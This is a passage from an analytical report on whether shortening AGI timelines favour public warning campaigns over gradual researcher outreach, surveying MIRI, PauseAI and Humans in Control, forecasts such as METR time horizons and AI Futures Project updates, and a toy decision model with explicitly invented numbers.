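Almost none of this advice makes sense if AGI is twenty-five years away. Colbourn also thought that AGI, once built, had at least an even chance of ending in catastrophe. That belief would support a moratorium however far away AGI was, but it wouldn't be a reason for a graduate student to quit research this spring. The months he was worried about have passed without the catastrophe, which counts against his forecast but doesn't refute it, because he had said only that time might be that short.

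Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour gave honesty as their main reason. Their *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) argued that people who privately wanted AGI development to stop but publicly backed milder measures were misleading everyone and making those who spoke plainly look like a fringe. It mentioned only in passing that the time left kept getting shorter, although Conjecture had said earlier that year, in *AGI in sight* (2023), that there was a significant probability of AGI in less than five years.

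### PauseAI and the small chance of months

PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma started on Discord in 2023, recruited ordinary citizens from the start, so it had no period of gradual outreach to abandon. However, it bases its case for urgency on AI timelines.

PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* (2024) begins its case with how fast chips, data and algorithms were all improving. It then cites Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the predicted date for "weak AGI" had moved from 2057 to 2026 in about three years. To count as weak AGI, a system had to pass a Turing test, do well on the SAT and on a test of language understanding, and finish the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system that did all this could still be a long way from threatening anyone's life. By PauseAI's count, GPT-4 had already met two of the four conditions.

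PauseAI was more worried about what it called the "Ilya threshold", after Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. An AI would cross it by becoming better than Sutskever at AI research, and might then be able to improve itself. PauseAI conceded that nobody knew when this would happen, but said "we need to act on the small chance that we could be months away."

PauseAI's argument, unlike MIRI's or Colbourn's, doesn't require anyone to believe that AGI is probably near. PauseAI cited Kokotajlo's estimate at the time of a 15% chance of AGI in 2024. Someone who accepted that estimate would have expected no AGI that year, but could still have thought a 15% risk far too high to ignore. The argument was therefore not much weaker after 2024 passed without AGI. It does require a response that takes effect within the few months the estimate covered.

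PauseAI later planned on a much slower schedule. In 2026 its leaders Matilda da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* of reaching a critical mass of support in two to three years. They thought they could organize fast enough to make a difference on a wide range of plausible timelines, though evidently not on all of them. A movement on that schedule would have been too late if AGI really had been months away.

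Timelines were also no longer the main reason. Da Rui and Fournes wanted a mass movement because voters were not pressing politicians to act. They imagined an expert from the campaign group ControlAI giving a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing. She believes it but does nothing, because acting would hurt her politically and no constituent has written to her about it. Something similar had happened to them in Brussels that February, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

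The organizations had reasons to hurry that didn't depend on when AGI comes. States were building AI into public services and defense, which would make it harder for them to act against the companies that supplied it. Industry lobbying was already strong, and political parties were starting to take opposing positions. Even a forecaster who expected AGI in 2050 could agree, for these reasons, that a treaty would be easier to get now than later.

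### From researcher outreach to Humans in Control

Short timelines appear at first to have moved Vael Gates, who interviewed the 97 researchers in 2022, from gradual outreach to public campaigning. Gates later founded Arkose, the nonprofit that held calls with machine learning professionals, and then handed it to a successor. They next ran event content at FAR.AI, a research organization, according to its staff profile, *Vael Gates*. In January 2026 they founded Humans in Control, which organizes American volunteers across party lines to press for AI safeguards.

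Gates's public explanation doesn't mention a change in timelines. In its announcement, Humans in Control (2026) wrote that Gates had seen grassroots advocacy as an important gap. It considered a lack of political will the main obstacle to safeguards, and thought large groups of people working together could help remove it. Humans in Control gave much the same reasons when it applied for money to organize students: governments had to act, an organized public helped persuade them to, and most Americans were already concerned about AI.

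There is also no sign that Gates had come to see researcher outreach as too slow. After leaving Arkose, Gates praised the new director and looked forward to seeing where she would take the organization. Gates may well have private views about how soon AGI will come, and these may have partly influenced the decision to leave. But anyone who cites Gates's career as evidence for the timeline argument is assuming that motive.

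Humans in Control is planning mainly around the 2028 US presidential election. It is organizing in early primary states, where candidates may still be forming their views on AI, and it wants the winner to take meaningful executive action in early 2029. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, became executive director in August 2026 to build the organization over several years. The group also supports efforts to get safeguards from the current administration. It wrote that it was building something flexible enough to change targets, and was not relying entirely on one "AI capabilities timeline".

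People who were sure that AGI was very close would probably not choose such a plan. Under the November 2026 forecast from Kokotajlo's group, AI at the level of top human experts could well exist before 2028, a full year before the next president takes office.

Humans in Control also doesn't lead with extinction. Its three rules are that AI should help people rather than replace them, that companies and governments should be responsible for harm, and that nobody should build AI they cannot control. Volunteers talk about jobs, scams and children's safety as well as catastrophe. So Gates's move was much more a change of audience and aim than a switch to explicit warnings.

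The table includes MIRI's decisions of 2017 and 2020, when its concern about time did not yet lead it to the public.

| Author and date | Old audience | New audience | Stated reasons | Part played by timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, April 2017 | AI researchers in general | Leading AI companies, safety groups and funders | Fewer newcomers will matter if AGI comes soon | Large, but in favor of quieter outreach |
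| MIRI, December 2020 | Technical researchers | No change | Its main research had largely failed | Large: research was too slow for the deadline |
| Bensinger, 2022 | Machine learning researchers | Mostly the same, in blunter language | Worried researchers don't tell their colleagues | Small: he wanted speed but set no deadline |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | The AI industry | The public and governments | Safety research is far from ready; outsiders react more sensibly | Moderate: safety may take thirty years or more, with no date for AGI |
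| Colbourn, May 2023 | People in AI safety and AI companies | The public and governments | AGI may be months away and alignment is years behind | Decisive |
| Leahy and Gabe, 2023 | AI safety insiders | Everyone, with the same message in public as in private | Honesty; coordination among people who want a halt | Slight: one passing remark |
| MIRI, January 2024 | Technical researchers | Policymakers and those who influence them, including the public | Research is too slow; the public is receptive; the Overton window has moved | Moderate: one of three developments, added to timelines that were already short |
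| MIRI, May 2024 | Technical researchers, whom it still values | Policymakers, their advisers and the public | Few others speak candidly; audiences are tired of politics; the request is very large | Small: a reason to prepare an off switch, not a reason for bluntness |
| PauseAI, 2024 | None | The public and politicians | AI is improving quickly and nobody can align a superintelligence | Large: a small chance of months is enough |
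| da Rui and Fournes, 2026 | None | Voters in many countries | Politicians lack voters who care about the risk | Moderate: a limit on how slowly the movement can grow |
| Humans in Control, 2026 | None for the group; machine learning researchers for Gates | American voters and presidential candidates | Political will is the main gap; the 2028 election is an opening | None stated |

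## Did AI progress turn out faster than expected?

In 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years, much sooner than most of the field did. But other researchers had just brought their forecasts forward by more than a decade.

### Researchers' forecasts before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), received answers from 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted. In all three surveys, the main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work.

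The combined forecast hardly changed for six years. It gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the first survey and by 2060 in the second, which 738 researchers answered in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A year later, the date moved to 2047 in a survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24. The date for a 10% chance moved less, from 2029 to 2027.

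The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every human occupation, which sounds like almost the same event, and their 50% date was 2116, compared with 2164 a year earlier. The dates themselves are therefore not very reliable, but both forecasts moved earlier.

The public Metaculus forecast for "weak AGI" that PauseAI cited also moved about three decades closer over a period that included the release of GPT-4. In 2016, the researchers expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022.

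In 2023 it was reasonable to say that AI was ahead of expectations, but harder to defend the claim that AGI was probably only a few years away. The researchers' combined forecast put the chance of high-level machine intelligence arriving within MIRI's nine years at between 10% and 50%, and within four years at about 10%.

### Later, then sooner again

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and develops into superintelligence during 2027. Not everyone who wrote it thought this was the most likely outcome. Eli Lifland's median estimate for the first step, a superhuman coder, was 2030.

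The group's forecasts became later and then earlier again. In December 2025 it used a new model to forecast when AI would reach the level of an "automated coder", at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028, and that Lifland had moved his by a similar amount.

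The group also compared the scenario with what had happened. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey the group had chosen to track, although the group thought people were paying much more attention than a year before.

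The August forecast gave most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version of the forecast, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

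The result depends heavily on the starting figures. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4. The date moves to spring 2030 with a starting uplift of 1.04, and to late 2027 with a starting uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from the employees' answers.

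In November the group changed its forecast much more sharply, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The term refers to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They published quickly because of the urgency and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

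| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full coding automation, then superintelligence | Both in 2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All of the forecasters: probably in 2027 |

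Other forecasts from 2026 gave later dates. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR described a model with only eight parameters that predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the experts' median forecast for AGI, under a demanding definition, was 2050. Both forecasts predate the evidence from the fall.

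### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the system has an even chance of success. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer.

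The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the AI spends on it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached about two hours in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

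Growth in time horizons had also accelerated. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* calculated from a later METR update that horizons doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2025, or grew roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found an acceleration around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, perhaps because models had no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

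The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. An AI can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

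A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff used AI. He estimated that the best models would have a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability in September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). When he used the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

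Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on time horizons, but staff who trust a model more may give it harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam also estimated METR's measure from a general index of AI capabilities, not by running METR's tasks.

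METR has tried to close the gap itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relayed MIT Technology Review's account of the results. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, the researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

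### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI speeds up AI research, forecasts based on past trends will put AGI further away than it is. The most detailed outside investigation of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

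*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised. He noted that the public models alone could still be read as one sudden jump on an otherwise steady trend, and that the acceleration became clear only when unreleased models were included.

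Few outsiders can check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast therefore relies on an estimate that has a wide range and is based on mostly secret evidence.

OpenAI's evidence is easier to examine. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the figures for 13 models, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until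 February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. OpenAI's gains in that period came mostly from later stages of training. A factor of seven measured against such a slow period is therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up research.

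Loss also leaves out a large part of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve but noted that loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's loss data showed a break in trend, but two indexes that combine many test results did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on December 5, METR researchers hypothesized that this mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

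P-Zero Research tested research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in P-Zero's preliminary results on tasks whose outcome can be checked. But in METR's update, models failed to design useful tests of AI, a task without a clear right answer. AI may therefore match experts' research judgment on some questions while remaining poor at deciding what is worth measuring.

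In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could do much of this work without making overall progress much faster, so the remark is weaker evidence than METR's investigation of Anthropic. The internal Google figures that Naam used also suggest that AI could reliably finish only short pieces of Google employees' work.

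Research at Anthropic has thus probably sped up, but this is hard to verify, and there is no good evidence yet that every leading company has seen a similar speedup. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a growing gap between what AI can do on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work, and they don't assume that automated research leads to superintelligence.

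### From AGI to superintelligence, and to everyday life

People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how soon superintelligence will follow. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration METR reported keeps compounding. She made this calculation without having seen the redacted evidence.

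The AI Futures Project's August model made the step from an automated coder to AI at the level of top human experts slower than before, because companies have to train new models before they can benefit from better methods. Co-author Brendan Halstead added a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make the step last at least six months. He also thought it was quite unlikely to take more than five years once AI began improving computer hardware as well.

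Superintelligence might also come from running many copies of a human-level AI. A DeepMind paper from June 2026 described a scenario in which the number of copies grows tenfold each year, from 1,000 to 100 million in five years, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026). If the copies shared what they learned and thought a hundred times faster than people, they could together amount to a superintelligence even if no single copy improved. The paper also described six obstacles that might prevent this.

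How soon AI changes most people's lives is a separate question. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect that to depend on how quickly people and organizations adapt, because they have to change how they work before they can make full use of new AI abilities. In METR's tests, for instance, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic checks. Some adoption has been very quick, though. The AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years.

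Suppose two people both expect AGI in 2030, but one expects superintelligence in 2031 and the other in 2040. The robotics student who would finish the slow route in 2038 would be seven years too late to help make it safe under the first forecast, but would have two years to spare under the second. Slow adoption may give people time to deal with lost jobs in either case, but it offers little protection from a dangerous system that a company is running internally. It could also mean most voters have seen few effects of AI in their own lives by the time such a system exists.

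## Does having less time favour explicit warnings?

Even if AGI is closer than most researchers thought in 2016, people worried about it should not necessarily stop persuading researchers one by one and start warning everyone. A public campaign also takes time, may not work, and can embarrass the people who run it if AGI comes late. A small model shows how these factors affect each other.

### A model with invented numbers

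An organization can spend its money on gradual outreach or on a warning campaign. The outreach is worth an amount G if AGI is more than six years off, and nothing if it comes sooner. The campaign works faster, so it is worth W if AGI is more than two years off. But if AGI is more than ten years off, the campaign also does an amount of harm C, because people see it as a false alarm and trust the next warning less.

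The chance that AGI is still absent after t years is 2^(−t/m), where m is the median number of years until it arrives. With a median of nine years, AGI has a 50% chance of being absent after nine years and a 25% chance after eighteen. The two plans are equally good when

G × 2^(−6/m) = W × 2^(−2/m) − C × 2^(−10/m)

Let G be 1 and C be 0.3. All the numbers, including the two, six and ten years, are invented, so the results show only how the answer changes with the inputs.

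If the median estimate is nine years, as in MIRI's 2023 staff poll, AGI has an 86% chance of being more than two years away, a 63% chance of being more than six, and a 46% chance of being more than ten. Outreach is then worth 0.63, and the campaign is worth 0.86 × W minus an expected false-alarm cost of 0.14, where W is the good the campaign would do relative to successful outreach. The campaign is the better choice if W is above about 0.90.

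A shorter timeline greatly strengthens the case for explicit warnings. With a median of 20 years, the break-even value of W is about 1.10, so the campaign has to do more good than outreach. With a median of four years, the break-even value falls to 0.575.

Having less time doesn't settle the matter, though. If a campaign is worth 0.7, outreach is better at a median of nine years, but the campaign is better at four. If the campaign is worth only 0.4, outreach is better at all three medians, and at 1.2 the campaign is better at all three. Two people who agree about timelines can still disagree about what to do if only one of them thinks governments will listen.

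Both plans also become worth less as the median falls. Outreach is worth 0.81 at a median of 20 years and 0.35 at four. At four years, a campaign could therefore be slightly better than outreach and still probably fail.

### When the campaign is slow

Two years is optimistic for a campaign that needs to get a law passed. PauseAI's leaders hoped to reach a critical mass of support in two to three years, and politicians would still have had to act after that. The table gives the break-even value of W if the campaign takes longer and everything else stays the same.

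| Median wait for AGI | Campaign takes 2 years | Campaign takes 5 years | Campaign takes 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| 9 years | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| 4 years | 0.575 | 0.97 | 1.63 |

If the campaign takes five years, it needs to do nearly as much good as outreach, even with a median timeline of four years. If it takes eight years, two more than outreach, shorter timelines increase the good it must do instead of reducing it, because the campaign is then more likely than outreach to finish too late.

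Less time favours whichever method is faster. People who use short timelines to argue for warnings assume that a public campaign can reduce the danger sooner than persuading researchers can. That might be true of a campaign that gets engineers to quit or a company to delay a model, but it is less obvious for one that seeks a treaty.

*AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), which Siméon Campos posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as simeon_c, gives reasons to doubt that having less time favours explicit warnings. Campos argued that advocates first have to make people aware of a danger and change public opinion, and that politicians take notice only when their constituents care. He thought a shift in opinion large enough to move the US government on extinction risk would probably take more than seven years. He was 70% confident that national policy would not have strong positive effects if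 AGI came before 2030. The strong measures he had in mind were something like forcing companies to isolate their best models from outside networks during training.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, describes the same mismatch: "Technical progress is measured in months; policy progress, in years." A treaty would usually take at least as long as a national law, since several governments have to agree on it and then check that the others comply.

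Haydn Belfield, commenting on Campos's post, thought this was too pessimistic. He found it very unlikely that governments would leave such a powerful technology alone. He said people in the 1990s and 2000s had expected private companies to lead in cyber weapons, but states ended up directing all the largest attacks. He also pointed out that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, already required companies to manage the risks of general-purpose systems and keep them under human oversight.

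Campos replied that governments do ambitious things mainly when the public isn't paying attention. Once the media and voters care about an issue, he argued, politicians do the least that will satisfy them. He expected this to happen with AI. Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI believed almost the opposite, that politicians do nothing about AI because too few voters care. If Campos was right, a successful public campaign could quickly produce a law that doesn't restrict the dangerous training runs. In the model, this means that W is low and that a short timeline doesn't raise it.

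### The same premise, the opposite advice

Unlike the campaigners, Campos advised people to avoid publicizing the risk to the general public if AGI was coming before 2030. His post compared what people should do in that case with what they should do if AGI came later. Amber Dawn Ace helped him write up his ideas, and he published the post on December 19, 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT came out.

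His reason was that it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful. A government that hears both may care only about the power and start building AGI itself. If AGI was far off, governments would learn how powerful it was anyway, so advocates would lose little by talking about the risks, but if it was close, silence might keep governments out of the race until the end.

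He was only 60% confident that avoiding publicity made more sense before 2030 than after, and even if it did, it could have been a poor idea in both periods. Misha Yagudin, a commenter, found these probabilities confusing for that reason, and said it would be more useful to know how much better a strategy became.

Campos also limited his advice against publicity to the period when governments knew little about AGI. Once they were discussing it, he wrote, talking about accidental risks was probably a good strategy. During 2023 the majority leader of the US Senate asked a roomful of people for their probability of doomsday. By Campos's own condition, his advice stopped applying within about a year, and anyone who repeats it today needs a different reason.

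His other advice for short timelines has held up better, and it is awkward for the campaigners. If AGI came before 2030, he expected one of fewer than 15 existing companies to build it, most likely OpenAI or DeepMind. Persuading a researcher there might lead to more work on alignment, less work on capabilities, and a better chance that the first AGI would be safe. He was 85% confident that making these companies more security-minded was more promising on short timelines than on long ones, because on long timelines there would be more companies to persuade. He also recommended prioritising senior researchers and highly motivated young people over undergraduates who planned to finish a standard course of study first. Senior researchers were much harder to persuade, but he guessed that one would be at least ten times as valuable as a junior researcher over the next five years.

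This is still outreach, but it is faster and aimed at fewer people. MIRI made a similar choice in 2017, when shorter timelines led it to concentrate on insiders. In the fast case, a skilled engineer took about two years to go from first contact to a safer system. If the outreach in the model takes two years instead of six, the campaign breaks even at a W of 1.23 for a median timeline of 20 years, 1.16 for nine and 1.08 for four. The timeline then has little effect on the break-even W, because both plans finish at the same time.

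An advocate for warnings could reply that there aren't many such engineers, or that people paid by an AI company are the hardest to convince, as Yudkowsky complained in TIME. Both claims are plausible, but they are about which people will listen, and someone could hold them whatever timeline they expect.

### Do warnings speed up the race?

Campos discussed his fear of publicity at length with Karl von Wendt, a novelist who writes in German as Karl Olsberg and was about to publish a book about AI running out of control. Von Wendt's first novel on the subject was a bestseller in 2007. In *VIRTUA*, a forum post about the new book, he says his expected wait for AGI shrank a lot after he took part in a research program called AI Safety Camp. He and Campos therefore both expected AGI fairly soon, but they disagreed completely about whether to tell people.

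Von Wendt thought anyone able to build AGI was already trying. He quoted Vladimir Putin, who said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He argued that progress in AI, rather than public talk about its dangers, draws people to AGI. He also thought advocates couldn't talk to scientists without the public hearing, since journalists read scientific papers, and that it had probably been too late to keep the subject quiet since Arthur C. Clarke wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

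He also thought publicity would help. People find it hard to believe in a danger they have only seen in films and that nobody respectable mentions. As long as everyone admires AI, the engineers who make it more capable are seen as heroes. If most people came to see strong AI as a threat to their children, those engineers might think differently about their work.

Campos replied that most politicians and business people had no idea what was happening. At a large AI conference two months earlier, very few participants had known about GPT-3. He said the biggest training runs probably cost no more than $200 million, and a country like France could put $50 billion into AGI on its own if its leaders understood what it was. He urged von Wendt, a novelist, not to publish until he had talked to people in government and industry. He thought the engineers cared about what their colleagues in San Francisco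 admired, not what the public did, so von Wendt should write for them.

The Putin quotation was weak evidence. Belfield, who sided with Campos here, pointed out that Putin had been encouraging schoolchildren to study science and had praised other technologies in much the same way. Von Wendt later said the quotation wasn't essential to his argument.

There is better evidence that warnings have attracted builders before. Yudkowsky, who spent years warning about superintelligence, had a part in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the leading companies trying to build it. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, traces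 his influence on a DeepMind co-founder and on the early AI investments of that funder, Peter Thiel.

That history is limited evidence about public campaigns. Hagey describes how Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring superintelligence sooner, so his enthusiasm may have been part of what attracted people. His influence also spread through a small circle of investors and technologists. If the history counts against any approach, it counts at least as much against quiet conversations with technical people.

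Nobody knows what would have happened without Yudkowsky. Commenters mostly argued about this in response to *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which argued that talk of doom and AI progress reinforce each other. One commenter accepted that he had helped bring about OpenAI but doubted that it had made much difference compared with what others would have built instead. Another thought OpenAI had sped up AI progress. A third compared blaming Yudkowsky to blaming Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima.

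Several commenters agreed that profit had since become a much stronger motive than anything said about doom. That seems right, because a company that can already see the revenue learns nothing about AI's value from a campaigner. A warning therefore probably does much less harm now than in 2015, at least among companies. But a government that has not yet paid attention could still react as Campos feared.

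An investor who is told that AGI is coming soon will conclude that there is money to be made soon, unless he is also convinced that AGI could kill him. Campaigners who lead with timelines therefore run a greater risk of encouraging investment in AGI than those who lead with the danger and say that nobody knows the date.

The model can account for the race by letting the campaign change the median. If other groups continue with outreach that takes six years, and a badly received campaign draws a government into the race and shortens the median from nine years to seven, the chance that their outreach finishes in time falls from 63% to 55%. If the campaign instead wins a partial slowdown and the median grows to twelve years, their chance rises to 71%. These figures are invented, like the others, but they show why people on both sides care so much about this dispute. A campaign that changes the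 date of AGI helps or harms everyone else working on the problem, including those who never agreed to it.

### Planning for one date

The model so far includes a range of possible dates. Planners often treat the median date as certain, and doing so here changes the advice.

If AGI is certain to arrive in exactly 20 years, the campaign breaks even at a W of 1.30, because a false alarm is also certain. If AGI will arrive in exactly nine years, both plans finish in time and the campaign breaks even at 1.00. If it will arrive in exactly four years, outreach is worthless, so any campaign that does some good is better. When arrival dates were spread around medians of 20, nine and four years, the break-even values were 1.10, 0.90 and 0.575. Planning for a single date therefore makes timelines look far more decisive than they are, especially to people who expect AGI soon. A median of four years still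 leaves a 35% chance that AGI takes more than six.

A commenter on Campos's post, alexrjl, made the same complaint about its references to people who "have" a timeline of five to ten years, or of fifteen to twenty. He thought it nearly indefensible to hold one date given so much uncertainty, and said that moving a median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. (In the model, moving it from nine years to seven lowers the break-even W from 0.90 to 0.81.) He worried most about risky plans, which can look good to someone who is sure that time has nearly run out, though for most people the gain if AGI comes early doesn't make up for the damage if it comes late.

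Campos partly agreed. He said that funders and the movement as a whole should spread their efforts over many possible arrival dates for AGI, and he wanted some money to go to projects that would help only if AGI came late, even though he expected it early. But he thought planning for a whole distribution was too hard for one person or organization, and that each should pick a year by which to have solved its part of the problem and work toward that. He also thought that funders were too cautious, and that when time is short they should fund an important organization with good but not ideal founders now rather than wait two years for better ones.

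In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord allows for the spread of possible timelines using the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to a real effect on readers. He estimates about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI, the kind that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, will arrive within those five years. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have if he ignored AI, and he should switch to his second-best project on these grounds only if it is worth more than 80% of that value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

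The same discount applies to gradual outreach. It is large under the forecasts of Kokotajlo's group from late 2026 and modest under Ord's, but outreach keeps some value under both.

### Is it better to act as if AGI will come early?

A planner who accepts the full range of forecast dates still has to decide which ones to prepare for. Several people have argued for giving early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify.

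In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) noted that work done long before a danger arrives is often badly aimed, because nobody can yet see what the danger will look like. Someone might spend ten years on a problem that turns out not to matter. Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Changing a movement's direction, learning a skill, and recruiting people who then recruit others all bring benefits for longer if they happen sooner. Work with many stages that must be done in order, such as building a skyscraper, also gains from an early start.

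Experts' median estimates for the arrival of roughly human-level AI were then 2040 to 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, Ord recommended building up people and knowledge first and leaving most of the specific research for later. He thought that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grew too fast could lose its values or collapse. Gradual outreach fits this advice, which applies less when the timeline is shorter. But a mass campaign also depends on recruitment. On Ord's account, having less time is a reason to move from recruitment of any kind toward direct work, such as fixing the systems that companies are about to release.

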